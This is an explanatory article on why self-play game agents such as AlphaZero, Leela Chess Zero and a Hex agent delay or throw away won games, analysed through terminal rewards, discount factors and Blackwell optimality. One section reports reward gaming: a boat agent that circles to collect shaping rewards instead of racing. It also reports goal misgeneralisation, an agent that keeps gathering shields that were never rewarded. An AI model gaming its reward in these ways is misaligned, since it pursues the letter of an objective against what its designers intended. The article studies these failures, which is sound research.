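# Unintended strategic habits in self-play agents and how far their rewards explain them

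## How self-play training works and what it rewards

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without examples of correct play. Because its opponent improves whenever it does, the agent always has a well-matched opponent. The best-known case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in December 2017. AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and reached a superhuman level at all three within 24 hours.

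Self-play agents develop habits that nobody programmed into them, some admirable and some seemingly odd. For instance, an agent in a winning position may delay the winning move while making sure it can still win. A common explanation is that the agent receives its reward only when the game ends, and the reward is the same for a slow win as for a fast one. Whether this explains all of the habit or only part of it depends on details of the training loop.

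### One round of training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which is built around a single neural network. Given a board position s, the network outputs a policy p, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value estimate v, which predicts the final result. This is written (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training starts with random θ, so neither output is useful at first.

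Before choosing a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, preferring those with a high value so far, a high prior (the network's probability for the move before the search begins) and few earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a position new to the search, it stops, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running total of every move along the path. *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero* (Boeckx and Neyt, 2026), which restates the algorithm, defines a move's value as its total divided by its number of visits. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

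The search ends by converting each move's visit count into a probability, and these probabilities are written π. A move that received 400 of the 800 visits gets a probability of one half. During training, the agent draws its move at random from π. It also adds noise to the priors at the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect. In matches, it always plays the most-visited move. So if it plays a slow winning move in a match, the search visited that move more often than any faster one.

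The same network plays both sides until the game is over, and the rules then supply the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. For every position in the game the program keeps the search probabilities π and the result z, seen from the side of the player to move. Training adjusts θ, a small step at a time, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network valued a position at v = 0.6 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and training raises v. The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the network gave them 0.5 each, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.56 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term is regularisation,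 which discourages large parameters. It multiplies the sum of the squared parameters, ‖θ‖², by a constant c that sets the strength of the penalty.

The network learns to predict what the search will prefer and who will win. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games, with 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, let a new network generate games only after it beat the old one by a margin of 55 per cent. AlphaZero dropped that test and always generates games with the latest parameters, but neither method measures how long a win took.

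The loss has no term for the length of the game. A position two moves before checkmate and a position sixty moves before it both have z = +1 if the player to move goes on to win. But length can still affect the result. Silver and colleagues stopped games that exceeded a maximum number of steps, recording chess and shogi games as draws and scoring Go games from the final board position. Under the rules of chess, threefold repetition or fifty moves without a capture or pawn move also makes a draw, and the network's chess inputs include counters for both. In chess, delay therefore doesn't reduce the winner's reward unless it turns the win into a draw.

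### Terminal reward, return and discount

The result z is a terminal reward, one that the agent receives only when the game ends. Reinforcement learning theory deals with the general case, in which any step may bring a reward, and takes the agent's objective to be the highest expected return. The return G is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step by which it lies beyond the next one:

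G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward that follows the next move, R₂ the reward after the move following that, and so on.

The shortest possible checkmate in chess, the "fool's mate", shows how the return depends on γ. White moves a pawn to f3, Black moves a pawn to e5, White moves a pawn to g4, and Black's queen gives mate on h4. If each move by either side counts as one step, Black's rewards are 0, 0, 0 and +1. When Black is about to move the pawn, the winning move comes two steps later, so the return is γ², which is 0.81 if γ = 0.9 and 1 if γ = 1. When Black is about to move the queen, the return is 1 for either value of γ.

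Now suppose that Black, with the mate available, makes an idle pawn move, that White replies with another, and that the queen gives mate one turn late. Measured from the moment when Black could have won, the return has dropped from 1 to γ². An agent with γ = 0.9 has lost almost a fifth of the reward by waiting, and an agent with γ = 1 has lost nothing. (In a real game the idle move would be a blunder, since White could use the turn to defend. Delay is free only where no defence exists.)

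AlphaZero uses a discount factor of γ = 1. Boeckx and Neyt describe the factor as "typically set to 1 in AlphaZero", and the 2017 loss function implies the same value, because the game's result, z, enters it without any adjustment for time. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, a successor that learns without access to the rules. They contrasted it with AlphaZero, which they say DeepMind designed for "undiscounted terminal rewards of ±1". MuZero kept γ = 1 for board games but used 0.997 for Atari video games, where the agent scores points throughout play. At 0.997, a reward keeps about 74 per cent of its value after a delay of a hundred steps, so even a discount this slight makes a quick win worth noticeably more than a very slow one.

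There are good reasons to use an undiscounted terminal reward. Board games end, so they don't need a discount to keep the sum of rewards finite. Rewarding only the result also avoids a well-known problem: an agent that earns points for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. But the feedback is sparse. The agent gets one number at the end of a long game, so it takes many games to learn which moves contributed to the result. Boeckx and Neyt therefore try reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning.

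### What makes a habit unintended

A habit is unintended when the designers neither specified it nor would have chosen it, even if it loses no games. Both conditions must hold, because designers welcome some behavior they didn't specify. AlphaZero, for example, discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, astonished Go experts with Move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count Move 37 as a desirable surprise but admit they have no objective way to separate desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

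That admission applies to delayed wins too. Calling them unintended means guessing what the designers would have wanted, and the guess seems fairly safe for anyone who wants a program that plays well by human standards. A researcher who wanted only a high win rate might reasonably not mind them. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar concession about benchmarks, where the aim is to see whether an algorithm can reach the stated objective and using a loophole is as acceptable as any other method.

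Ordinary match results will not reveal a habit that doesn't affect who wins. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a champion program, drew 72 and lost none, and that score would have been the same if every win had taken twice as long. Stockfish also resigned once its own evaluation had stayed at −900 centipawns (a deficit of about nine pawns) for ten moves in a row, so a game could end well before checkmate. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) argues more generally that performance alone cannot show whether a system is "right for the right reasons". It studies an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges of the board. That agent has the best-documented habit of delaying wins.

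### Rewards that permit and rewards that favour

A reward-structure explanation traces a habit to the behaviors that the reward reinforces or scores equally. The claim can be weak or strong, and evidence for the weak version does not support the strong one.

In the weak form, the reward permits the habit because the habitual move has the same expected return as the move the designers would have preferred. This explanation is incomplete. If slow and fast wins are worth the same, something other than the reward must explain why the agent settles on delay. It might be the prior, the way the search distributes its visits, or an accident of the random starting parameters.

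In the strong form, the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat in the video game *Coast Runners*. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, and they added a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy under that reward was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly, and the agent learned to do so. The reward is enough to explain the habit in this case. A competent learner should find the circling, and a better learner should find it sooner.

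Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. This suggests that habits of the strong form get worse as agents improve. We can't predict the same for the weak form, because at an exact tie the reward favors neither keeping the habit nor dropping it.

For delayed wins, an undiscounted terminal reward supports the weak form, and in one case the strong form too. At γ = 1, any gain in the probability of winning, however small, outweighs any delay that doesn't trigger a rule making the game a draw. The reward therefore favours the slow path if that path is slightly safer, or if the agent's value estimates make it look safer.

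### Why the cause matters

Two established terms cover most of the ways a trained agent can perform well at something its designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In goal misgeneralisation, as described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent receives correct feedback during training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

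These failures need different fixes. Correcting the boat's behavior requires a new reward, since more training on the old one would only make it better at circling. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that needed different training instead. They trained it to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple grid world, in episodes of 25 steps, and let it pick up shields for protection. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields long after it had destroyed the monsters, at the expense of apples, though shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained with the same reward in episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved properly.

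However, we can't assume that more and better training will help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes agents that fail in new situations through incompetence from agents that competently pursue the wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the usual remedies for poor generalisation may not fix the second kind of failure and may do harm.

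A delayed win fits neither term well. The agent still wins, which is what the specification was for, so "gaming" overstates the matter. The habit can also appear in positions like those the agent met in training, not only in unfamiliar ones. If the weak form is right, more games of the same kind will not teach the agent to prefer speed, because fast and slow wins both earn +1. Discounting the reward or subtracting a small penalty for each move would create that preference. So would a rule that makes the search choose the shorter of two certain wins, with the reward unchanged. If instead the agent delays because its network fails to recognise the quick win, changing the reward may not remove the habit, and the fix has to address whatever the network failed to learn.

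## Delayed wins in Hex and chess

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to build a chain between their own pair of opposite edges. A game cannot end in a draw. Stones never move or leave the board, so a game on a 9×9 board lasts at most 81 moves.

Hex has no counterpart to the fifty-move rule in chess, so a wasted move costs nothing as long as the winning connection holds.

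### The Hex agent's endgames

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Charles Lovering and colleagues studied an agent that Andy Jones had trained for his research on how playing strength grows with computing power. The agent's network has eight layers, and its tree search covers 64 nodes per move. Playing first, it won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, a program that combines tree search with hand-written rules and plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The first player can always win Hex with perfect play, so the agent lost about 8 per cent of those games from a winning position.

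Lovering and colleagues composed one endgame by hand in which Black, to move, can win immediately by playing cell B, which completes the chain. Black can also play cell A, which forms a bridge, a link that either of two empty cells, B and C, would complete. White can fill only one of them, so Black fills the other and wins a turn later. The researchers ran the agent's search on this board 100 times, and in most runs it gave A a higher probability than B, though they don't report the exact number.

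The agent had found the quick win. Its search valued B at 1, which means a certain win, and gave it a high probability. But A also had a high value, and the search usually selected A.

The other endgame arose in self-play. Three bridges, which White cannot break, connect Black's chain to both edges. Black needs one more stone in each bridge to finish, so a move in any of their six cells brings the end closer. Sometimes the agent instead played a seventh cell, G, which does nothing useful. In 49 of 100 continuations from this position, it took more moves than it needed. The paper reports the agent's move values inconsistently, with most above 0.98 in a caption and all above 0.99 in the text. On either figure, the agent rated useful and useless moves almost equally.

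To measure waste more broadly, the researchers generated boards containing a dead cell, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills it, or a captured cell, which one player effectively owns already. The agent then played both sides to the end. Even after full training, it filled such cells in 25 per cent of the tests. Because the losing side can waste moves too, this figure is not a rate of delayed wins.

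MoHex plays B in the hand-composed position because its programmers hard-coded it to complete the winner's connection. A simple rule is therefore enough to produce quick finishes. But MoHex differs from the agent in many ways, such as its built-in detection of connections, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the agent's reward.

Lovering and colleagues attribute the delays to the objective, because nothing in the loss function encourages a faster win. They infer this from the formula and didn't retrain any agent with a discount to see whether the delays went away. They also picked both positions by hand, so the 49 in 100 figure applies to one endgame, not to the agent's play in general. They conclude cautiously that the agent is sometimes "either blind or agnostic to a winning move". The values in the hand-composed position support "agnostic", and the team also used forced positions,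 where only the move under study avoids defeat, to test what the agent had learned.

### Leela Chess Zero and "trolling"

There are many more games of chess, but nobody collected them under controlled conditions. Most come from Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero for chess. Volunteers donate the computing power for its self-play games. Its developers acknowledge that it shuffles, which means moving pieces without making progress. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) describes a new network output that predicts how many moves remain and lists less shuffling among the hoped-for benefits, but gives no figures for how often Leela shuffled.

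Users call the habit trolling. In forum posts, they report that Leela gives away pieces for nothing, promotes pawns to rooks instead of queens, and walks its king around the board while a mate is available. A user named 123 (2020) raised the subject in the project's discussion group, in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* Dietrich Kappe, who trains specialised endgame networks for Leela, replied that the results were quite good and "the games are just ugly". Another regular, glbchess64, wrote that Leela gives up pieces when it predicts that the result will stay the same or improve. Others disagreed and insisted that Leela was unable to win some won endgames.

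The habit may also reduce the chance of winning from drawn positions. In the same discussion, Warren D. Smith recalled a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen. He accepted that the position was probably a draw before and after, but thought Leela had lost reasonable winning chances against an opponent who might err.

These threads are good evidence of what users saw but much weaker evidence of the cause, and their explanations conflict. On the computer-chess forum TalkChess, corres (2018) argued in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* that Leela needed a larger network and many more training games. Another user there claimed that a bug in the fifty-move rule had affected almost all the training of the version then competing. If so, the bug may have caused some of the early shuffling. Dave Whipp suggested in the project's group that Leela might simply be short of time by the endgame.

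By 2020, posters in the thread were discussing search. OliverBr (2020), in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, thought Leela was weak in any position far from those in its training. Another user, MOBMAT, distinguished finding any winning line from finding the shortest one, and asked who would care whether a mate took 10 moves or 30. A third, carldaman, recalled that Komodo MCTS, a tree-search version of another chess program, also trolled its endgames. That would suggest the search was responsible rather than Leela's network. But carldaman was repeating from memory what Komodo's developers had said, and they had blamed the combination of tree search and endgame tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with few pieces.

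### Three kinds of delay

Users call several different behaviors "trolling". Sometimes Leela delays but still wins, and sometimes it delays until the position is no longer winning. In other cases, a move that looks like idling is a mistake that has already turned a won position into a draw.

Leela clearly delayed a win without losing it in a game that OliverBr posted in the same TalkChess thread. It played Stockfish 11 in May 2020 and gave mate on move 192, though OliverBr considered the game won from move 40. On move 128 Leela pushed a pawn to within one step of promotion, and Stockfish's search found that Leela could force mate in seven moves. Leela instead moved its king and knight about for six moves before promoting the pawn to a rook. On move 143 it moved that rook away from the knight it was protecting, and Black's king took the knight.

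That left king and rook against a bare king, an elementary win. But Leela kept its king on the two leftmost files, far from Black's king, from move 161 to move 176. The king then moved back towards the centre, and Leela gave mate on the 49th move after the capture, just before the fifty-move rule would have allowed a draw. OliverBr had noticed the same pattern in other games. He wrote that Leela plays properly only when the rule is about to apply, and that it looks as though Leela is "torturing the losing side".

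Leela's evaluations fit that description. They fell from about +70 pawns just after the capture to +7 on move 183, although the pieces on the board stayed the same. The most likely reason is that the search had begun to find lines that ended in a draw under the fifty-move rule. If so, Leela stopped delaying once further delay risked a draw.

In other games the change comes too late. Laskos (2020), in *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, ran 100 games between Leela and Fruit 2.1, a weak program by current standards, starting from endgame positions. Each side had 15 seconds plus a quarter of a second per move. Each program won 17 games, and the other 66 were drawn. Guenther Simon reviewed the games and reported that Leela often reached a totally won endgame and then let it run to a fifty-move draw, mostly when it had a king and rook left.

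In the game Simon posted, Leela played Black with a pawn one step from promotion against a bare king. On move 17 it promoted to a rook, which he found "completely incomprehensible", and it then played fifty more moves without giving mate. Fruit's search found a forced mate against itself on moves 50 and 61, but Leela missed it both times.

Leela's evaluation stayed between +17 and +48 pawns from the promotion until move 61. It then dropped to +5 on move 62 and to zero on move 66, one move before the draw. The swings between +17 and +48 are smaller than they look, because Leela converts its value estimate q, which runs from −1 to 1, into hundredths of a pawn. The formula that Leela Chess Zero had announced five months earlier is

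evaluation = 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q)

If the match used this formula, +17 pawns corresponds to a value of about 0.97 and +48 to about 0.99. So for over forty moves, Leela rated its position as an almost certain win whichever move it played. The Hex agent rated its position much the same way when it had three bridges, but its position was still winning after the delay.

The two chess games differ in speed and possibly in the network, so they can't show why Leela reacted in time in one and not in the other. Simon wasn't sure whether to blame the network, the very shallow search or something else. Laskos thought the network or the short time limit might be responsible. When he gave another Leela network 100 seconds plus one second per move, he saw no trivial misses in the first ten games. The sample is small, but it suggests that losing the win may depend on how far ahead the search can look.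 *Endgame analysis*, a thread on another chess forum, contains a similar complaint that when many moves win, Leela with a T60-generation network doesn't seem to look for the best one and can throw the win away.

Plain mistakes are harder to recognise by eye. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to find them. They tested Leela on all the non-trivial won and drawn positions with three or four pieces in which at least one legal move would spoil the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece positions and 714 in about 20.6 million four-piece positions.

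In one position the researchers examined, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela chose the drawing move. Its network valued the position at 0.91 after that move and at 0.85 after the better winning move, so the search kept returning to the wrong one. It switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations, far more than the researchers normally allowed. To a spectator this would look like one more aimless king move by the winning side, but Leela chose it because it had misjudged the position, not because the moves were equally good.

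A program that doesn't know how to win can also seem to be delaying for a whole endgame. Bishop and knight against a bare king is a win, but a hard one to carry out. Jordache (2018), in *Leela slowly but surely learning the bishop & knight checkmate*, followed an early network from about the time of its first success, one mate in 50 tries. In the other 49, an observer would have seen a program with a winning advantage making no progress. Longer training fixed some of this, and the later network in the tablebase study had no trouble with the simpler three-piece mates.

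Leela gave away some pieces for another reason. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explained that version 0.17.0 could use a tablebase to look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but only straight after a capture or a pawn move. Leela might have a seven-piece position that it rated as a 99 per cent win. By giving up a piece, it could reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, so Leela rated it as 100 per cent. The sacrifice was correct according to the tablebase, but Leela then had to find the win without help, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it would otherwise have won or drawn.

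Spectators misjudge positions too. In the same TalkChess thread, a user called muxecoid complained in 2018 that any proper modern engine would have won Leela's endgame against the program Pedone. Another user checked the final phase in a tablebase and found that it was a theoretical draw, even though Leela had a rook and a pawn against a bishop. muxecoid replied that Leela had exchanged pieces too early, which would mean it had made an ordinary mistake some moves earlier. Without a tablebase or a very deep search, nobody can reliably tell whether an engine is delaying a win or no longer has one.

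A tablebase that records only results will not settle every case either. In the game against Fruit, each of Leela's moves after the promotion left a position that king and rook can win, ignoring the fifty-move counter. None of those moves was a mistake under the definition that Haque and colleagues used, yet the game was drawn. Finding such cases requires the distance to mate as well as the result. Haque and colleagues had those distances, but they left to future work how Leela behaves when it keeps a win but delays mate, and how often it then runs into the fifty-move rule.

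## What an undiscounted terminal reward leaves undecided

Suppose a chess player can either give mate at once or follow a safe route to mate on the fortieth move. Both choices earn a total of 1 under AlphaZero's undiscounted terminal reward, because the thirty-nine moves before the slower mate each earn 0.

### Every safe path is optimal

V(s) is the best return that the winning side can guarantee from position s, so V(s) = 1 in a won position. A move is worth as much as the position it leads to, so every move that keeps the win is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0 or −1. The reward therefore doesn't rank the moves that keep the win, and an agent that looks for the most valuable move could choose any of them. With king and rook against a bare king, most legal moves keep the win.

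Every policy that keeps the win is therefore optimal, provided the game also ends. An agent that moves its king back and forth may keep a winning position indefinitely without receiving the +1. Hex always ends because the board fills up. Keeping the win in chess also guarantees an end if the fifty-move counter is treated as part of the position. When the counter has one move left, an idle king move gives up the win, although the same move would have kept it ten moves earlier. Leela's drawn game against Fruit is an example of an agent misjudging the counter.

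Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, saw agents fail the same condition in a much simpler game. Two chess kings start at opposite ends of a board three squares wide and nine long, and a player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end. A game with no winner after 180 plies (single moves by either side) is a draw. Some positions offer both a fast and a slow win. In one, Black has a move that wins in 11 plies and another that wins in 15, and all other moves lose. Agents trained on a plain reward of +1, 0 or −1 made moves that were winning in theory but delayed the win until the game reached the ply limit. Because a draw pays 0, the agents did learn to stop delaying, but slowly.

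The reward for losing is also the same, −1, whether the loss takes two moves or forty. Schmidt and colleagues found that the same agents, even at the end of training, didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions.

An agent can face this tie without any self-play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate Stockfish 16's evaluations and had them play without looking ahead. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves, and the researchers converted all of these reports to a win probability of 100 per cent. In one game against a human, their smallest network chose a mate in five when it could have forced mate in three. The researchers report that their program plays somewhat randomly in such positions and sometimes fails to win at all. They worked around this by using Stockfish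 to play these positions.

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in SOLIS, a chess engine that also learned from Stockfish's win probabilities. A mate in 1 and a mate in 20 both count as 1.0 for SOLIS. In one example game, it had many winning continuations for several moves in a row but drew on move 87. The last pawn move had come only twelve moves earlier, too recently for the fifty-move rule, so a repeated position probably ended the game. SOLIS had no reason to make progress because its winning moves scored the same, and it couldn't guard against repetition because it doesn't see the game's history, which the paper lists as a separate weakness.

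These two programs have no discount factor and were not trained by self-play, but like AlphaZero they have a target that gives every certain win the same value. Equal values are therefore a plausible cause of dithering in general, though we can't tell from these programs how much of AlphaZero's own delay comes from them.

### Delay by counting

An agent that gets the same reward for winning now or later is indifferent to delay and may play the finishing move at any time. An agent that preferred delay would avoid that move for as long as the rules allowed. Indifference can still produce long delays, because there are usually many ways to keep a win and few ways to end the game.

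Suppose that m moves keep the win, that exactly one of them ends the game, and that the agent picks among the m at random. It finishes on any given turn with probability 1/m. The probability that it finishes on turn k is

(1 − 1/m)^(k−1) × 1/m

and the average of k under this distribution is m. With 20 safe moves, the agent takes 20 turns on average to do what it could have done in one. About half of such games end within 14 turns, but roughly one in thirteen is still going after 50.

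The calculation assumes that m stays the same from turn to turn, that the finishing move remains available whatever the opponent does, that each choice is independent of the last, and that the agent knows exactly which moves are safe. None of these assumptions holds strictly. In Hex, every wasted stone fills an idle cell, which leaves fewer moves to choose from and reduces the average wait to (m + 1)/2 turns or less. In chess, fewer moves are safe as the fifty-move limit approaches, until only those that avoid the draw remain. An agent that read the counter perfectly would therefore never lose a win to the fifty-move rule, even if it had wasted many moves earlier.

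More often, finishing takes several good moves, and the time needed depends on whether an idle move undoes the progress. Suppose the quickest win needs two particular moves in a row, and the agent chooses at random among 20 safe moves each turn. It will take 40 turns on average if progress is permanent, but 420 (20 + 20²) if any idle move sends it back to the start. Hex endgames resemble the permanent case because stones never move. The chess endgame of king and rook against king is closer to the other case, because an idle move can let a cornered king escape. An agent choosing at random among safe moves would almost never mate there within fifty moves. Indifference alone could therefore explain why so many complaints about Leela involve a lone rook.

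Independence is the weakest assumption, because these programs rarely choose moves at random. Ruoss and colleagues' network normally plays the move with the highest predicted value, so choices that look random come from small prediction errors. These errors can favour the same unproductive move every time, or happen to favour the quick win.

The Hex agent in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* was clearly not choosing at random. From the position with three bridges it needed three useful stones, and it wasted no stones in 51 of 100 continuations. It must have had about an 80 per cent chance of choosing a useful cell on each turn (0.8³ is about 0.51). Six cells were useful at the start, so a random choice would do as well only if nearly every open cell lay in a bridge. The agent evidently kept some tendency to finish. In the hand-composed position, however, most searches favoured the slower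 move A over the immediate win at B. The reward explains neither tendency, so one place to look for the cause is the near-ties inside the search.

### How mistakes put a price on time

So far we have assumed that the winner never makes a mistake, but real agents do, and each extra turn is another chance to lose the winning position. If that risk is 0.01 per turn, the chance of still having the win after ten extra turns is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If mistakes lead to a draw, with a reward of 0, the expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.904. If they lead to a defeat, with a reward of −1, it falls to 0.904 − 0.096, or about 0.81.

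If an error turns a win into a draw, the expected reward after n extra turns is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the risk of such an error per turn. This has the same form as a discount of γ = 1 − ε. An agent that errs once in a hundred turns therefore has the same incentive to win quickly as a perfect agent trained with a discount of 0.99 per turn. The network learns this from its training targets. Winning positions far from the end of a game lead to +1 less often than those close to it, so their results average less than 1 and the network learns to value them slightly lower.

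Schmidt and colleagues observed that slack moves occasionally let an advantage slip away, and Ruoss and colleagues blame some of their program's draws and losses on small chances of error that add up over a longer game. Training games are more error-prone than match games because AlphaZero chooses some of its training moves at random. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on creative chess with AlphaZero, describes this randomness for the first 30 moves of each game. If the randomness stops there, most endgames in training involve fewer deliberate errors than openings do, so the pressure to win quickly is weakest in the endgame, where delay is most common.

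Each wasted turn lowers the expected reward by about ε, which shrinks as the agent improves, so the pressure to win quickly fades. At ε = 0.01, ten wasted turns lower the expected reward by almost a tenth. At ε = 0.0001, they lower it by a thousandth. No value network is that precise. In the position from the tablebase study, Leela's network rated a drawing move 0.06 higher than a winning one. Once the loss from delay is well below errors of that size, the agent can't detect it, so fast and slow wins are effectively tied.

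This predicts that stronger agents delay more, but the limited evidence mostly points the other way. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* found that the Hex agent filled dead and captured cells less often as it grew stronger during training, before levelling off at 25 per cent of tests. Schmidt and colleagues' agents also stopped timing out as they trained, and longer training improved Leela's bishop-and-knight mates.

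None of these is a fair test of the prediction. A weak agent wastes moves partly because it doesn't know better, and it learns better with training. Schmidt and colleagues' agents lost the win when they timed out, so the reward discouraged time-outs throughout. The prediction concerns only wasted moves that an agent makes when it already knows the faster win and risks nothing by waiting. The 25 per cent that remained in Hex might be of that kind, since by then the agent could use every winning pattern the researchers tested, but the test doesn't show whether the agent was indifferent to speed or still didn't know the faster win. If training reduces ignorance but increases indifference, total waste could rise or fall.

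### What a discount does to the winner and the loser

A discount factor below 1 removes the tie. If the game ends after T more moves, counting both sides' moves, a win is worth γ^T and a loss −γ^T. (This has one more factor of γ than the earlier formula for the return, but the extra factor scales every outcome equally and changes no comparison.) At γ = 0.99, a win is worth 0.904 in 10 moves and 0.669 in 40, while a loss is worth −0.904 in 10 moves and −0.669 in 40, so the winner hurries and the loser stalls.

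Designers usually want stalling too, because it amounts to the stubborn defence that Schmidt and colleagues' agents never learned. But a discount can also make a losing agent too passive. Suppose the discount is 0.99 per move and the agent can hold out for 60 moves with no hope of winning, which is worth −0.99⁶⁰, or −0.55. It can instead set a trap that decides the game in 10 moves and works 15 per cent of the time, which is worth (0.15 − 0.85) × 0.904, or −0.63. The discounted agent gives up its only chance of winning in order to lose later. Without a discount, holding out is worth −1 and the trap is worth −0.7, so the agent sets the trap.

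The side that is winning has the opposite incentive. Suppose it can choose between a sharp attack that wins 90 per cent of the time and a slow plan that wins 99 per cent of the time, with no draws. The attack ends the game in 10 moves and the plan in 40.

| | Attack: 90% in 10 moves | Plan: 99% in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

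Each entry is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, multiplied by γ^T. The two options have equal value at a γ of about 0.993. At γ = 0.99, a discount meant only to discourage slow play makes the agent prefer the attack and lose ten times as often as it would with the other option.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, added two discounts to an AlphaZero-style program for this purpose, because many of its training games were approaching a limit of 250 plies. The search multiplies values by 0.99 for every ply they travel back up the tree. The training target consists of probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. To discount it, the program mixes the actual result with an even three-way split, and the result's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.998 for each remaining ply. For a won position 100 plies from the end, this weight is 0.998¹⁰⁰, about 0.82, and the target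 becomes roughly 88 per cent win, 6 per cent draw and 6 per cent loss. The win probability minus the loss probability is also about 0.82, so the mixture has the same effect as discounting the result.

The program did start finishing its games, but Braun doesn't attribute this to the discounts. An earlier design had left the last part of very long games out of the main training data and searched those positions only briefly. During the worst stretch, between 27 and 32 per cent of games reached the limit. Braun restored the missing endgames and changed several other settings at about the same time as adding the discounts, but never tested the discounts separately, so it is unclear whether they help the final program. The reward seems an unlikely cause of the failure, because a program that has hardly trained on endgames will struggle to finish them whatever γ is.

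### Result first, length second

Designers who want quick wins without losing more games need γ close enough to 1 that game length matters only when results are equal. David Blackwell formalised this idea in 1962. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a policy as Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

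To see what this does to a game, write γ = 1 − δ with δ very small. Then γ^T is approximately 1 − δT, and the expected return becomes

E[z·γ^T] ≈ E[z] − δ·E[z·T]

where z is the result and E stands for the average over possible games. As δ shrinks towards zero, any difference in the expected result E[z] eventually outweighs the δ term. Only when two policies have equal expected results does the δ term decide. If both policies are certain to win, it favours the smaller average T. If both are certain to lose, z is −1, the sign flips, and it favours the larger.

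This matches the general theory. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Blackwell-optimal policies as those that rank best on a series of criteria applied in strict order, starting with the average reward per step. A board game gives no reward after it ends, so over an unlimited future that average is 0 for every policy and cannot separate them. The second criterion amounts to the total reward, which here is the game's result. Game length matters only at the third, which compares policies that tie on the first two.

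When γ is exactly 1, as in AlphaZero, the δ term vanishes, and an agent that calculates perfectly is indifferent between certain wins. If γ is even slightly below 1, the δ term makes that agent prefer a faster certain win to a slower one.

*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) notes that in reinforcement learning it is generally unknown how close to 1 γ must be. The threshold also depends on how close the options' chances of winning are. For the plan to be preferred to the attack, γ had to be above 0.993. If the attack won 98 per cent of the time instead of 90, the threshold would rise to about 0.9993.

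A designer also can't simply set γ to 0.999999. A win now and a win 39 moves later would then differ by 0.00004, which is too small to distinguish from the network's errors, so the two would still be tied in practice. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) similarly concludes, based on numerical precision, that γ should in practice be at least as high as the threshold but not too close to 1. An agent with rough value estimates may have no good setting, because a γ low enough for it to detect the delay may also make it lose more games.

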